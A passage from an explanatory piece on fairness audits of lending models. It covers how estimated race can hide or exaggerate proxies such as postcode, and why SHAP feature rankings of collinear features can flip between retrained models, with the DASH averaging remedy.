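All of these tests require a record of each person's group. Lenders rarely have one for race, so they often estimate it from surnames and addresses. Errors in these estimates can hide a proxy.

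In an example from Sharma, two groups are the same size, and the estimate gives every true member a 90% probability of membership and everyone else 10%. If 95% of the people in some region belong to the group, their average estimated probability is

$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86.$$

The true share meets the 95% threshold for $B = 19$, but the estimated share falls below it. Sharma addresses this by lowering the threshold to 86%, which requires measuring the accuracy of the estimates on a sample of people whose race is known.

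Using estimated race makes gaps in approval rates look smaller in the same way. If a bank approves 90% of one group and 10% of the other, weighting each decision by these race probabilities gives rates of 82% and 18%, so the gap appears to be 64 points instead of 80.

Both calculations assume that, within each true group, the errors are unrelated to the feature or decision under test. This assumption fails when someone tests postcode against a race estimate based partly on addresses. Estimated race can then exaggerate a proxy's effect as well as hide it. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, 90% of the people in each postcode belong to one group, and an auditor assigns everyone to the majority group of their postcode. If a classifier approves everyone in the postcodes where the first group is the majority and no one elsewhere, it will seem to approve all of the first group and none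 of the second, although the true rates are 90% and 10%.

### When an audit comes down to a coin flip

Even with accurate records, it can be hard to say which of two correlated features a model relies on more. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear (strongly correlated). A faithful ranking reflects the model it describes, a stable one doesn't change when someone retrains the model, and a complete one always puts one feature above the other.

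If two features are nearly interchangeable, training can produce two equally accurate models, one that relies more on the first feature and one that relies more on the second. A faithful and complete ranking has to put the features in opposite orders for the two models, so it can't be stable. This proof has been checked by computer and assumes only that such pairs of models exist.

A second theorem applies this to fairness audits. Suppose an auditor uses SHAP to check whether a proxy for race, such as postcode, ranks above an ordinary feature, such as income. Under the theorem, if the two features are collinear and similarly important on average, an audit of one model ranks the proxy higher with a probability of about one half. Audits of two separately trained models would then give different rankings about half the time.

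How close the probability is to one half depends on what "similarly important" means. The theorem's condition allows the average importances to differ by more than one standard deviation of the variation between training runs. But Caraker and colleagues also give a formula for how often the order reverses:

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\mu_j - \mu_k|}{\sigma_{jk}}\right),$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\mu_k$ are the average importances, $\sigma_{jk}$ is the standard deviation of their difference across training runs, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by one standard deviation, the less important feature comes out on top only 16% of the time. The result is a true coin flip only when the averages are almost equal.

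Their simulations agree with the formula. When two correlated features had equal weights in the function that generated the data, their order reversed in nearly half of the comparisons, however strong the correlation was. When the weights were 1.5 and 0.5, the order never reversed. Correlation alone therefore does not make an audit unreliable.

The randomness comes from training, not from the test. Two auditors who compute exact Shapley values for the same deployed classifier, using the same data and removal rule, will get the same results. They can be right that this classifier relies more on postcode than on income even if retraining would reverse the order. But they can't conclude from one model that the bank's training procedure tends to produce classifiers that rely more on postcode.

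The proposed remedy, DASH, trains many models and averages their SHAP scores. Caraker and colleagues report that with at least 25 models, fewer than 1% of rankings reverse, and interchangeable features are ranked as tied. They suggest that a lender whose models alternate between income and debt-to-income ratio should tell refused applicants that both were main reasons.

An answer averaged over several models is stable, but it may be wrong about the model that made the decision. If the deployed classifier uses only income, an applicant who reduces their debts without earning more will be refused again. Averaging suits a regulator who wants to know what a bank's methods tend to produce, or a bank that also makes its decisions by averaging the models.
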